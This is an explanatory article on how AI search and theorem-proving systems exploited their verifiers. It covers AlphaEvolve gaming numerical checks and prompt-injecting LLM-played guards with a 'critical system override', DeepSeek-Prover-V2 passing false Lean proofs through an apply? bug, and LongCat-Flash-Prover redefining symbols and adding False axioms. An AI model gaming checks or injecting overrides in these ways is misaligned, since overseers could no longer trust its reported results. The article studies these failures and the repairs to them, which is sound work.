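A graph is a set of points, some of which are connected in pairs. Its edge density $\rho$ is the share of pairs that are connected, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are connected. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density in very large graphs. Alexander Razborov had already solved it, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the answer.

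AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The verifier plotted each graph by its two densities, joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area under those lines, with a smaller area counting as better.

The plotted curve was meant to be achievable at every edge density, but the verifier guaranteed this only at the 100 points. It also treated the straight lines between those points as achievable, which is wrong because the true curve bulges upwards between certain densities.

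Two graphs are enough to show the error. Divide the points into two equal groups and connect every pair from different groups. The edge density is 1/2 and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. Both graphs are the best possible. Between them, the true minimum is

$$t_{\min}(\rho)=\frac{(1-s)(2+s)^2}{18},\qquad s=\sqrt{4-6\rho}$$

Halfway between the two, at $\rho = 7/12$, the minimum is 0.119, but the straight line gives 0.111, which no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. Every graph it supplied was genuine, but the total area was smaller than the true minimum.

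The repair uses two facts. Removing connections never creates triangles, so the minimum can't be higher at a lower edge density. And adding connections raises the triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density. From each point, the new verifier therefore draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and it measures the area that lies under all of these lines. For the two graphs above, the results are:

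| | True minimum | Original verifier | Repaired verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle density at $\rho = 7/12$ | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Area from $\rho = 1/2$ to $2/3$ | 0.0194 | 0.0185 | 0.0288 |

The repaired score can be too high but never too low, and AlphaEvolve can reduce it only by supplying good graphs for the densities in between. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

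To make the task harder, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of numbers, not what the problem was. The language model therefore couldn't tell a legitimate improvement from an illegitimate one, so it would be unfair to call the original result cheating. Once a search has reached the true minimum, any further gain has to come from an exploit, which fits the earlier prediction about problems where legitimate progress is impossible.

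The researchers noticed the error because the score beat a proven optimum. On an open problem, the same error could have looked like a new record.

### Spikes and clusters

The first problem that the group tried ended in exploits every time. It asks for a function $f$ that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

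Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The verifier estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually found a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

Georgiev and colleagues don't describe the function, but a simple example shows how an integration routine could give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the routine samples a function at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. If the function equals 100 in a strip of width 0.0001 around each sample point and zero everywhere else, its true integral is 1. But every sample equals 100, so the routine estimates the integral as 100.

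Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so a spike can't go undetected. With that restriction, AlphaEvolve improved all the previous bounds the group tackled on the related problems.

In another exploit, AlphaEvolve used a degenerate polygon. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every vertex would have four others at the same distance from it. Tao reports that the first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place. For instance, a 12-sided polygon could have four vertices clustered around each corner of a triangle. Each vertex would then be at almost the same distance from all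 four vertices at another corner, and if the clusters were tight enough, the differences would be smaller than the verifier's tolerance.

The published verifier scales the polygon to a standard size and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Shrinking a cluster of vertices tenfold reduces the differences in distance about tenfold but the divisor a hundredfold, so clustering no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but found none with four.

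### Language models as verifiers

In two side experiments, AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that relied on cheap language models. In the first, its programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. They could pay to see a function's value at a point or to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and was instructed not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that made the oracle repeat the formula, and the best programs just extracted it this way as quickly as possible.

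The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the oracle was often wrong about difficult questions, so the score became noisier.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, who tell the truth or lie according to different rules, and prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time. The strategy averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "If I asked you whether P is true, would you say yes?"

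Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The language model inside AlphaEvolve then proposed "prompt injection", inserting text that overrides another model's instructions. The winning program gave the guards a "critical system override" that told them to answer truthfully from then on, and it averaged the full $110.

This comes close to tampering, since the message changes how part of the harness behaves. Unlike in the triangle problem, the model also wrote that it was attacking the simulation rather than solving the puzzle. But the verifier had first marked down a correct answer. If the guards had understood the first strategy, AlphaEvolve would have had nothing to gain from the override.

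### Repairs and what they cost

Several other verifiers include precautions against exploits, though Georgiev and colleagues don't say whether an actual exploit prompted each one:

| Problem | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | All contacts must lie inside a cube of side 100 |
| Point sets with no large convex polygon | Points almost coincide or almost form a line | The score is minus infinity |
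| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | A near miss counts as a meeting | Whole-number coordinates and lines given by fractions |
| Moving a sofa around corners | The sofa cuts through a wall between two recorded positions | Only parts that provably stay inside the corridor count |

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors by storing numbers as fractions, so one third is stored as 1/3 instead of a rounded decimal. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, and the verifier can score the object by the less favorable one. Both are slower than ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, so a search routine with a fixed time limit can try fewer objects. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote both a fast verifier that they called leaky and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Limiting coordinates to whole numbers rules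 out some arrangements of points and lines.

Searching with rounded numbers and using exact ones only at the end takes less computation. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for a bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Each program that AlphaEvolve evolves runs for about five hours in floating-point arithmetic. A separate program then rounds the solution to fractions and recalculates everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a bound chosen so that the approximation can't make the result look better than it is. The search could still waste time on a program that exploits rounding errors, but the exact recalculation would keep those errors out of the certified result.

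Conservative scoring deals with conditions that a verifier can test only at sample points. Suppose a function has to stay positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $(x-0.45)^2-0.001$ passes, with a value of 0.0015 at both 0.4 and 0.5, although it is negative at 0.45. If the test points are a distance $h$ apart and the function's slope never exceeds $L$, then

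$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(\text{nearest test point})-\frac{Lh}{2}$$

Here $L$ is 1.1, so a conservative verifier would require a value above 0.055 at every test point, and the function would fail. But $(x-0.45)^2+0.01$ would also fail, even though it is positive everywhere. To accept it, the verifier could place the test points 0.001 apart, which lowers the required value to 0.00055 but takes about a hundred times as many tests.

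The loss from scoring conservatively can be small. For a three-dimensional version of the sofa problem, AlphaEvolve's best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 by the conservative method and about 1.84 by the researchers' estimate. Even the lower figure exceeds the volumes of the two earlier candidates, which are roughly 1.74 and 1.77.

Making a verifier stricter can also remove the differences in score that guide the search. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends large penalties against reward hacking but also partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Georgiev and colleagues likewise scored the cylinders by how far each pair was from touching, and this worked better than they expected counting the touching pairs to work. But partial credit also rewards objects that are only nearly right.

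A tolerance is safe if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. AlphaEvolve used such a guarantee to show that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The verifier added up the overlaps between spheres, and once the total was below about $10^{-20}$, the researchers could convert the arrangement into an exact one.

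Human inspection can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it takes expertise. A surprising score also isn't always an exploit. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve did slightly better than the expected bound for primes around one billion. The researchers concluded that this was an effect of the primes' limited size and would become negligible for larger primes. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of the result they expected. Their expectation was wrong because they had overlooked a condition in their analysis.

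Estimates of the human effort vary a lot. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts working over many months to find the hidden constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an algebraic geometry project, adjusting the harness until it matched the mathematical goal took more time than anything else. Georgiev's group probably needed less time because it could easily reuse a verifier for similar problems.

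### Exploits that go unreported

The published record of these exploits is almost certainly incomplete. In their conclusions, Georgiev and colleagues mention exploits of verifiers that tested conditions such as positivity only at separate points, but they don't describe any in their accounts of individual problems. For the polygon problem, they explain the repaired verifier and note that it prevents naive cheating, but only Tao's blog post describes the incident. Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* contains verification code for many of the 67 problems, but readers can't tell from a repaired verifier what went wrong with earlier versions.

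How much a paper's silence should count depends on how often researchers report the exploits they find. If $P$ is the initial probability that a project had an exploit and $r$ is the chance that its authors would mention one, then after a silent paper the probability is

$$\frac{P(1-r)}{1-rP}$$

With a starting probability of 50% that a search exploited an error in its verifier, a paper's silence lowers the probability to 33% if authors mention half of such cases, but only to 47% if they mention a tenth. Researchers have little reason to write about an error they fixed quickly, so 47% may be more realistic.

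Success rates also don't show whether a search exploited its checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, and its successor and the Lean prover AlphaProof together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but these results only count finished solutions.

In Georgiev and colleagues' project, AlphaProof translated a proof about one of AlphaEvolve's constructions into Lean, and they describe no exploit by AlphaProof. A Lean proof has no numerical tolerance or sample points, so the exploits in this section wouldn't work against it. But AlphaProof could translate only a fairly elementary proof in three dimensions. The researchers had to check the proofs for the four- and five-dimensional constructions by hand.

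Unreported exploits matter less when the final object is public. Anyone can check an arrangement of 593 spheres without trusting the search that found it, whereas checking the speed of a GPU kernel always requires another measurement. Some of AlphaEvolve's new objects still need that final check. They include several sets of points on a sphere that would improve on published records if they are exact. The verifier accepted them with errors below $10^{-8}$, and Georgiev and colleagues left it to future work to prove that exact solutions exist nearby.

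## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the Lean apply? bug

A Lean proof has no rounding errors to exploit, but the harness that reads Lean's output can still accept an invalid proof. On 30 April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. It set a record on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in the US and Canada. The appendix to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presented two of the model's PutnamBench proofs as examples of an unexpected skill. Neither proof was valid, but both used a combination of commands that made Lean drop its error messages, so the harness found no errors and recorded a pass.

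### The prover and its reward

The model comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each has a slow mode that writes out its reasoning before the proof and a fast mode that writes only Lean code.

DeepSeek trained the fast mode through expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempted problems that earlier rounds had failed to solve, and the proofs that passed the checker became training data for the next model. DeepSeek then improved the slow mode with reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model generated 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, proofs that departed from the model's own plan also received a penalty.

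That makes 8,192 proofs per step, enough for even a rare exploit to earn a reward. As in Kevin's training, the main danger is a problem on which only an exploit passes. Ren and colleagues reduced this danger, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing training problems that the model could already sometimes solve.

They ran all their tests with Lean 4.9.0, in the same environment as for V1.5. Huajian Xin, who worked on both versions, described that environment in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on Zulip, the Lean community's chat site. V1.5's harness relied on Lean's warning messages, and V2's presumably did too. A harness of this kind passes a proof if Lean reports no errors and no use of `sorry`, but doesn't check whether the theorem exists afterwards.

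When Lean 4.9.0 came out in July 2024, its developers assured users that the proof kernel still checked every result, but the kernel can only check theorems that reach it.

### How the bug worked

The tactic `apply?` helps people while they are writing a proof by searching the library for a lemma that fits the current goal and printing suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so the person can continue without an error about the unfinished step. A completed proof shouldn't contain `apply?`.

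The bug also involves universe levels. Lean sorts types into numbered levels to avoid paradoxes like those caused by a set of all sets, so `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, which belongs to `Type 2`, and so on. Writing `Type _` leaves Lean to work out the level. If nothing in the theorem determines it, Lean should report an error.

Thomas Zhu reduced DeepSeek's faulty proofs to a few lines, and Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, simplified them further. The result appears in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025):

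```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. The second line mentions a type with a blank level, which has nothing to do with the goal. Zhu traced what Lean 4.9.0 does with this:

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that proves `False`, so it prints some suggestions and inserts its hidden `sorry`. It labels this `sorry` as "synthetic", a label that is supposed to mean Lean has already reported an error there. In this case Lean hasn't.
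2. Lean finds that nothing determines the level of `Type _`. It raises an error and stops processing the theorem.
3. Lean doesn't print an error message that contains a synthetic `sorry`, on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error. The message about the level therefore disappears.
4. Because Lean stopped at step 2, it never adds `f` to the environment. The proof kernel doesn't check the theorem, and the usual warning about `sorry`, which comes at this later stage, never appears.
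5. The log contains only the suggestions, which count as information. The harness finds no error and no warning about `sorry`, and it records a pass.

Either ingredient would have given the proof away without the other:

| In the proof | Messages from Lean 4.9.0 | Does Lean add the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| `apply?` finds nothing | Suggestions and a warning about `sorry` | Yes, as an unfinished theorem |
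| A blank level and an ordinary `sorry` | An error | No |
| A blank level, and `apply?` finds nothing | Suggestions only | No |

Any attempt to use the false theorem fails. If the next line of the file cites `f`, Lean reports that the name is unknown.

DeepSeek's model got its blank level from a less obvious place. One of the two printed proofs is for a Putnam problem from 2005 about an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. If the matrix contains an $a \times b$ block of ones, the solver has to show that $ab \le n$. The model's argument was

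$$ab = \text{toNat}(ab) \le \text{toNat}(n) = n$$

`Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal number, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into an ordinary whole number. The two equalities are trivial. Proving the inequality in the middle is the entire problem, and the model left that to `apply?`. The argument never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the claim is false without it.

The detour through cardinals is mathematically pointless, but every cardinal has a universe level, and nothing in this proof determines it.

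### Three known cases

Readers caught the problem within a day. On 1 May, Wang Jingting wrote in Jiang's thread that both printed proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, asked whether the problem statements or DeepSeek's harness was at fault.

The other proofs people could inspect at the time were for miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in Lean, split evenly between a validation set and a test set. DeepSeek had released 439 solutions, 222 for the validation set and 217 for the test set. Auguste Poiroux ran them through a checking tool with Lean 4.9.0 and reported no problems. But this tool also relied on Lean's messages, so it could miss the same flaw as DeepSeek's harness. Minutes later Pietro Monticone spotted an `apply?` in one validation proof, and a text search found no others.

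The theorem is that if $n$ non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least $n$. This follows from the standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and the model had left that inequality to `apply?`.

The developer of a stricter checker called SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, then adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and tested the released solutions. SafeVerify rejected the false proof because the theorem was missing from the compiled file. The other 438 passed, although one needed a computer with more memory. The exploit rate among the released miniF2F solutions was therefore 1 in 439, or about 0.2%.

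The two printed PutnamBench proofs bring the total to three. Zhu confirmed that the one about matrices compiles without errors or warnings. The other, about counting pairs of polynomials, has an indentation mistake as printed, and Zhu couldn't get it to compile, but it contains the same two ingredients. The total could be higher, because DeepSeek hadn't released its other PutnamBench proofs.

### What happened to the PutnamBench score

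At release, Ren and colleagues reported that the large model had solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems. The figure is now 47, but the change does not correct for the two false proofs.

George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked all 49 proofs with SafeVerify and reported on 3 June that every one had passed. While reading them, Tsoukalas noticed small mistakes in the Lean statements of two problems that made those problems much easier than the originals. The checker had correctly accepted the proofs, since the mistakes were in the problem statements. After the statements were corrected, DeepSeek's total was 47 out of 657.

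The `apply?` proofs came from the small model and were not among the 49. They affected Ren and colleagues' separate claim that the small model's fast mode had solved 13 problems the large model couldn't, raising the combined total to 62. They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, while the large model never did. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they presented this as a technique for problems about the sizes of finite sets.

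Their own results gave a reason for suspicion. These are the scores with the largest number of attempts that they tried on each benchmark:

| Model and mode | miniF2F test set | ProofNet (textbook theorems) | ProverBench (mixed problems) | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fast | 75.0% | 24.7% | 49.5% | 23 solved |
| Small, slow | 82.0% | 29.6% | 51.7% | 11 solved |
| Large, fast | 78.3% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 16 solved |
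| Large, slow | 88.9% | 37.1% | 59.1% | 49 solved |

The small model's fast mode came last on the other three benchmarks but second on PutnamBench, where it solved twice as many problems as its slow mode. Either a real skill or an exploit that works on one kind of problem could produce this pattern. Nobody has published how many of the 13 extra proofs were false, so the total of 62 is unreliable.

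DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to posts in Jiang's thread on 4 August, DeepSeek now acknowledges that the small model used the Lean bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but maintains that the large model's output doesn't show this behavior. The revision also gives an example of the model exploiting contradictory assumptions in the CombiBench problem about infinite words whose period could be zero.

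*LeanTree* (2025), which introduces a proof search tool, also suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one did not, which would explain the gap between them.

The false miniF2F proof complicates this account. DeepSeek removed it from the released files and lowered the corresponding count in the paper from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18. That count is in a table of the large model's results, so GasStationManager concluded that the large model had probably written the false proof.

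The original table instead attributes all 18 solutions to an earlier stage of the project, in which the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 wrote proof plans and a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the details. The final large model attempted only the remaining problems. If the false proof came from this earlier stage, it probably also went into the training data, since expert iteration trains on whatever the checker accepts. The small model's fast mode learned from the same data, so it could plausibly have picked up the trick there. Expert iteration, and not only reinforcement learning, would then have helped spread it.

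### Which versions of Lean had the bug

Published accounts disagree about this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the bug to versions before 4.20.0, while Morrison and others on Zulip say that it ended with 4.12.0. The accounts conflict because people found three related bugs in the same few days:

| Bug | Affected versions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a blank level and `apply?` | Up to 4.12.0, including 4.9.0 | No error, and Lean doesn't add the theorem |
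| A definition marked `partial` that contains `apply?` | Until the third release candidate of 4.20.0 | No error or warning |
| An axiom check on a theorem with a blank level | 4.19.0, but not 4.18.0 | Lean reports an error, but the axiom check then lists no axioms |

DeepSeek's model exploited the first bug. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.13.0 by moving the check for blank levels to after Lean adds the theorem and warns about `sorry`. They don't seem to have made this change because of the exploit, which nobody had reported.

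The underlying fault in `apply?` remained, and on 3 May Zhu found a way to trigger it in the then-current version. The keyword `partial` marks a function that might never finish running, and Lean should give an error if it is used on a definition that isn't a function. When the definition contained `apply?`, that error also disappeared. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the fix for this second bug, so their date is right for the fault in `apply?` but too late for the false theorems.

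DeepSeek could therefore have avoided the exploit by using a newer version of Lean, but upgrading can also break proofs. When one Zulip user, RexWang, ran the released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems that they used. A model trained on the old names would keep using them.

### The argument on Zulip

People on Zulip disagreed about whether the model had exploited anything and about how serious the bug was.

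Zhu was at first skeptical of the suspicion that the model had fooled Lean's axiom check, and pointed out that DeepSeek's harness apparently didn't use one. Zhu thought the tool reading Lean's messages had probably missed some of them, perhaps because `apply?` prints hundreds of suggestions. Zhu called the overlap with the axiom-check bug a complete coincidence.

After running the proofs in a fresh installation of Lean 4.9.0 the next morning, Zhu changed position and now thought that the model had found and exploited the bug. The warning was missing from Lean's own output, so the tool that read the messages couldn't be the cause. `Cardinal.toNat`, which had appeared in the proofs "completely out of the blue", also supplied the blank level needed to trigger the bug.

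There is good evidence that training rewarded the detour. It has no mathematical purpose, so the small model's frequent use of it is hard to explain otherwise. Xin had also seen no `apply?` in V1.5's proofs. The first false proof was probably an accident, and selection could then have made the trick common. We can't tell from the model's output whether it represented the trick as a trick, because the fast mode writes no reasoning.

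Rute initially called the problem a soundness bug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician and Lean contributor, objected that the term strictly means that the proof kernel accepts something false. Here the kernel had accepted nothing. Massot described the axiom check as a convenience command and said the main fault was in an AI pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

Rute stopped using the term but still thought the discovery was important. Rute estimated that 99% of Lean users don't check their proofs with an external program, and said a student could use the same trick to cheat on homework. Part of this exchange was about the wrong bug, since the axiom check fails in Lean 4.19.0 but works in 4.9.0.

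Morrison agreed with Massot on the terminology, calling the problem a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` to prove anything else. Morrison also said that any AI pipeline should check that the theorem it reports as proved is in the environment.

This seems right, and it means the fault was in the harness, whatever one thinks of Lean's messages. But Massot's advice to rely on the proof kernel is harder to follow than it sounds. lean4checker, which rechecks compiled theorems with the kernel, also reported success on Zhu's example, because Lean had never stored the false theorem and there was nothing to recheck.

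### Why the trick stayed rare

Rute also asked why the model hadn't used `apply?` more, since it could have solved every problem that way. The question is a fair challenge to the view that models trained with reinforcement learning exploit every bug they find.

Ren and colleagues' results show how rare the exploit was. The large model failed to solve 27 of the miniF2F test problems in 8,192 attempts at each, so the harness rejected about 221,000 attempts, any of which could have passed by using the exploit. If the exploit were equally likely on every attempt, its rate would almost certainly be below 1 in 70,000.

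Even the small model's fast mode passed only 23 of the 649 PutnamBench problems compatible with Lean 4.9.0. It failed the other 626 despite 1,024 attempts at each. If it had learned a trick that worked on any problem, it would have passed nearly all of them.

Leni Aniva, who develops another Lean tool, suggested that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough for its output to converge on the trick. Another reason is that the trick requires a blank level as well as `apply?`, which on its own produces a warning and earns no reward. Writing `apply?` once is therefore not enough to discover the exploit, contrary to Zhu's remark, and training would have discouraged most uses of `apply?`. DeepSeek also chose training problems that the model could sometimes solve, so genuine proofs usually earned the same reward as the exploit.

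The trick probably also depended on the type of problem. `Cardinal.toNat` is natural to try when a problem asks for the size of a set, but much less so in algebra. This fits the earlier point that exploits cluster. It also counts against the prediction that reinforcement learning will quickly spread an exploit to unrelated problems, though one did spread during the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover.

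The small model still wrote such proofs in a Lean version without the bug. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran it on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15.0, where the axiom check shows the hidden `sorry`. Of the proofs that compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`, they had to discard 4 with a budget of 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128.

### Checks that would have caught it

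In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), Rute went through the checks that DeepSeek could have used. With Lean 4.9.0, they give these results on a false theorem of this kind:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors | Passes |
| lean4checker on its own | Passes, because there is no stored theorem to recheck |
| Axiom check | Fails, because Lean doesn't know the theorem's name |
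| Autograder for student homework | Fails, because the submission doesn't contain the theorem |

The axiom check is meant to reveal a `sorry`, but it works here only because it fails to find the theorem at all. A harness would have to treat the missing theorem as a rejection. If it only searched the output for the axiom behind `sorry`, it would still accept the proof.

An axiom check would have been an easy fix, since it takes one extra line at the end of the file, but it isn't sufficient in every version of Lean. In 4.19.0, the check finds no problem with a theorem that has a blank level and an ordinary `sorry`, and only the error message shows that something is wrong. Zhu therefore recommended rejecting any file with errors and then checking the axioms.

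*LeanTree* simply bans `apply?` by default. The ban restricts provers very little, because a finished proof can cite the lemma that `apply?` found, but it stops only this exploit. GasStationManager warned that the axiom check might miss the next exploit and advised developers to use the strictest available checking during training, even if it is slower.

The same kind of fault has since appeared in another harness. The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) builds proofs one tactic at a time, using a tool that reports after each step whether any goals remain. An old version of the tool didn't have the proof kernel check the terms that each tactic produced. The prover found 12 false proofs for problems in the miniF2F validation set, and the tool accepted them all. Lean rejected the complete file for one of them because the proof still contained a blank that Lean couldn't fill. The developers changed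 the tool to check the terms after every step, and now also run every finished proof through Lean directly.

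## LongCat-Flash-Prover and invalid proofs learned in training

DeepSeek's false proofs stayed rare, but another prover came to write mostly invalid proofs during training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper by a team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reports that the model's pass rate on its training problems rose sharply around the 80th step of reinforcement learning. By step 100, Lean compiled almost everything the model wrote, but most of it failed a stricter check.

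LongCat-Flash-Prover came out in March 2026. It has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion of them at a time. It translates math problems into Lean, sketches proofs, and completes them. It can also run Lean as it works and use the errors to revise. The team used Lean 4.15.

### What the first reward checked

The model often writes helper lemmas, smaller theorems that the main proof cites. In one of the team's examples, a Putnam problem from 1969, the goal is to prove that if 24 divides $n+1$, it also divides the sum of the divisors of $n$. The model's sketch has four lemmas before the theorem. Two give the remainders of $n$ when divided by 3 and by 8, and the other two use those remainders to show that 3 and 8 each divide the sum.

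With 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 28.9% of PutnamBench when it sketched helper lemmas first and 10.4% when it wrote each proof in one piece. A harness that banned all additions above the theorem would have prevented most of this gain.

The original harness let the model edit everything around the theorem. It checked only that the file compiled with no unproved statements and that the target theorem matched the one in the task. But a theorem's meaning depends on the text above it, so if an earlier line changes a symbol's meaning, the theorem can look the same and mean something different. The team traces this design to existing open-source evaluation tools, so other projects may have had the same weakness.

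### Nine patterns

The sudden rise in the pass rate made the team suspicious. When they examined the accepted proofs, they found nine kinds of exploit, which they illustrate with problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam. The table groups them by what they attack:

| Target | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | Replaces the theorem with a trivial one of the same name | "True if and only if true" |
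| Its definitions | Redefines a concept that the theorem uses | A power function that always returns 0 |
| | Gives a symbol a new meaning | Every number divides every other |
| | Changes a definition that came with the problem | A constant called `year` becomes 15 instead of 2025 |
| The assumptions | Adds an axiom | An axiom that `False` is true |
| | Adds a global variable that carries an extra premise | A premise that contradicts itself |
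| The processing of the file | Stops Lean early with the command `#exit` | The theorem comes after the command, so Lean never reads it |
| | Changes Lean's syntax or commands | A macro that suppresses errors |
| | Turns off safety checks with `unsafe` or `partial` | The theorem and a helper each cite the other as proof |

The target check was supposed to stop the first pattern. It does little to stop the others, because they can leave the theorem's text unchanged. The team doesn't count the patterns separately, so we don't know which caused the surge.

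### A theorem with a redefined symbol

Problem B3 is about a nonempty set $S$ of positive integers. Whenever $n$ is in $S$, every positive divisor of $2025^n - 15^n$ is in $S$ too. The task is to determine whether $S$ must contain all the positive integers, and the answer is yes.

For example, we can show that 7 is in $S$ by starting from 1, which is in $S$ because it divides everything. With $n = 1$, the difference is 2010, which is divisible by 3, so 3 is in $S$. The number 7 doesn't divide 2010, but with $n = 3$ it divides $2025^3 - 15^3$, so 7 is in $S$. A real proof has to show that every positive integer can be reached in this way.

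The exploit avoids this work by adding one line above the theorem:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

Lean looks up the meaning of its divisibility symbol for the type of number in question, normally trying the most recent definition first. The new line defines divisibility for natural numbers so that "$a$ divides $b$" is true for every $a$ and $b$. Every positive integer, including 7, now "divides" 2010. Any single member of $S$ therefore brings in all the rest, and the proof takes only a few more lines.

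The text of the theorem is unchanged. Lean reports no errors, and an axiom check passes because the file adds no axioms. The proof kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem it receives is about the new relation and is true. The line looks harmless because Lean users declare local instances for many legitimate reasons.

Changing a constant can have the same effect. Suppose the problem file defined `year` as 2025 and the theorem used that name. If the model changes the definition to 15, the difference becomes $15^n - 15^n = 0$, which every positive integer divides.

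### The syntax-tree check

To catch these exploits, the team wrote a small parser that converts a Lean file into a syntax tree, a representation of its commands, declarations and their parts. The harness now compares the submission's tree with the original problem's and looks for components that match the nine patterns. The team added this check to the reward and restarted training from step 80, and the pass rate didn't surge again.

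The check has to allow some things that look like exploits. When the model works on a long proof, the team's search system turns already proved lemmas into axioms to save space in the prompt. The model may cite those axioms but may not add its own.

It may also allow too much, since none of the nine patterns covers `native_decide`. The sketch for the 1969 problem uses that tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. If the final check accepts such proofs, it relies on Lean's compiler being correct.

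Another approach, which SafeVerify uses, is to compare the two theorems after Lean compiles them. In the B3 example, the compiled theorems would refer to different divisibility relations, so the harness would detect the change without a rule about local instances. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a prover whose training used a version of SafeVerify for tasks where the model could edit files freely. Mistral gives this version a list of target theorems and runs it on the finished work.

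Checking a syntax tree probably takes less compute, since the harness doesn't have to compile anything a second time. But the check needs a rule written in advance for each trick, and Lean lets users define new syntax that an outside parser may misread. Some Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) combine a text check with an axiom check on the main theorem and every helper. An axiom check would have caught the added axioms in Meituan's case but not the redefined symbols.

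### Why the exploits spread

An axiom stating that `False` is true works on its own, unlike DeepSeek's `apply?` trick. With it, the model can prove any theorem in one more line, so the exploit can earn a reward on almost any problem the first time the model tries it. Meituan's model could also test a file in Lean before submitting it, which would have helped it fix an exploit that didn't compile at first.

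The choice of training problems gave exploits a further advantage. Meituan dropped problems that the model kept solving on every attempt, since the model had nothing left to learn from them. On the remaining problems, honest attempts often failed. If an honest attempt succeeds half the time and an exploit always succeeds, their average rewards are 0.5 and 1, so training favors the exploit even on problems that the model can solve honestly.

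This also helps explain why the pass rate rose so suddenly. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 uses an exploit at first, and that each training step multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5. That rate is only an illustration, but the shape of the result doesn't depend on it:

| Training steps | Attempts that use an exploit | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 25% | 62% |
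| 25 | 72% | 86% |
| 30 | 95% | 98% |

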